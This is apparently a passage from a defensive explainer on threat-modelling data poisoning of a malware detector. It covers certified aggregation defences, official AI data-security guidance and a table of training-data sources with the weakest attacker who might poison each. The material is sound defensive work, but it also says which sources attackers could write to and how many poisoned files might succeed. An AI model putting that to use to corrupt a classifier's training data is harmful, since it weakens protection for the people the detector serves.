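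Later versions have improved on the method without removing this trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) cuts the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that no defence can do much better, though nobody has proved the conjecture in general. Under the conjecture, if learning to classify an input correctly takes at least n clean samples, a training set of N samples can tolerate roughly N/n poisoned ones. For example, if recognising some type of malware takes 10,000 files, a training set of a million files could tolerate about 100 poisoned ones.

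A vendor might get a stronger guarantee from the same proof if it assigned files to parts by contributor. Each contributor's files would then reach only one model, so the 80 to 20 vote would survive any 29 dishonest contributors, however many files each sent. To change the result, an attacker would need to control more accounts. The vendor would have to know who sent each file, and the parts would be uneven, since a large partner feed might supply more files than thousands of customers together.

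### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed government advice on securing training data is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with two other US agencies, CISA and the FBI, and with cybersecurity agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others.

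The guidance has ten general practices. Those most relevant to poisoning are tracking where data comes from, checking hashes for unauthorised changes, having whoever revises a dataset sign the revision, and restricting access. It recommends recording changes in a signed, append-only ledger so that nobody can alter the data without leaving a trace. Other practices, such as encryption and secure deletion, mainly protect the data's secrecy. They may keep an attacker from learning about the detector, but they don't prevent anyone from submitting a poisoned file.

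Companies that use other people's data should check it before storing it and consider asking suppliers to certify that it contains no known compromised data. They should get similar assurances about models trained by others. NSA and its partners also advise treating new data and user feedback as carefully as the original training data, and the attempts on Gmail support this advice.

MITRE's *Poison Training Data* lists two ways an attacker can introduce poisoned data, through a compromised supply chain or after breaking into the system. The official practices are strongest against the break-in, because a poisoned file from a supplier can have a valid signature, and a certificate that covers known problems doesn't rule out new ones.

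The guidance tells organisations to use data only from authoritative sources, to the extent possible, which is hard for an anti-malware vendor. It may be practical for harmless software, which the vendor can get from the companies that make it, but new malware has no authoritative source because criminals write it and strangers find it. For the malicious samples in its training data, the vendor has to rely on limits, independent labels and testing.

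### How to write the threat model

A threat model for a particular detector should begin with a list of every data source that can affect training, including the labels, any generator or downloaded model, and the files used to set the alarm threshold. For each source, the defender records who can add to it, who can change its existing contents, and what an outsider could find out about it. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend stating read and write access separately for every component, and describing the attacker's knowledge of each as perfect, limited or zero instead of calling the whole attacker white-box or black-box.

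For the imagined malware vendor, the result might look like this:

| Source | Who can write to it | What is public | Weakest attacker who might succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner feeds | Anyone who sends a file to a partner | That the vendor uses such feeds | A stranger whose files get wrong labels |
| Customers' uploads | Anyone who installs the software | That uploads happen, and that the detector is updated monthly | A customer with many accounts |
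| Analysts' labels | The analysts, and indirectly the authors of reports they trust | Perhaps the analysts' names | Someone who can write a convincing false report |
| Stored training set | 20 employees | Some of their names and jobs | Someone who steals one login |
| Downloaded models | Whoever published them | Everything about them | The publisher |

The last column is a guess until somebody tests it. The defender can take a private copy of the detector and attack it through one source with full knowledge but a realistic number of samples. If several well-designed attacks fail, the defender can leave that source for later. If one succeeds, the defender removes one advantage at a time (the exact features, then the real training data, then control of the labels) until every attack fails. The weakest attacker who can succeed is the one from the step before that. Removing the advantages in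 more than one order is worthwhile, because in the FAIL experiments on images, an attacker with less power sometimes did better.

Next, the defender estimates how many files, accounts and weeks of work the attack would take, and compares that with the effort of evading the detector. A poisoning route that takes far more effort than evasion is a low priority, unless it would give the attacker a lasting benefit.

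The finished threat model can be a few sentences long. For the partner feeds, it might describe an attacker who wants one piece of malware to pass, knows nothing about the detector's features, can query the antivirus engines, and can get 100 mislabelled files into the training set within a month. Each part suggests a defence. Limiting near-identical files reduces the number the attacker can get in, a second label makes the files harder to mislabel, and holding files for longer than a month gives the vendor time to notice the attack. After choosing a defence, the defender reruns the test against an attacker who knows about it, and repeats the whole exercise whenever the company adds a new data source.
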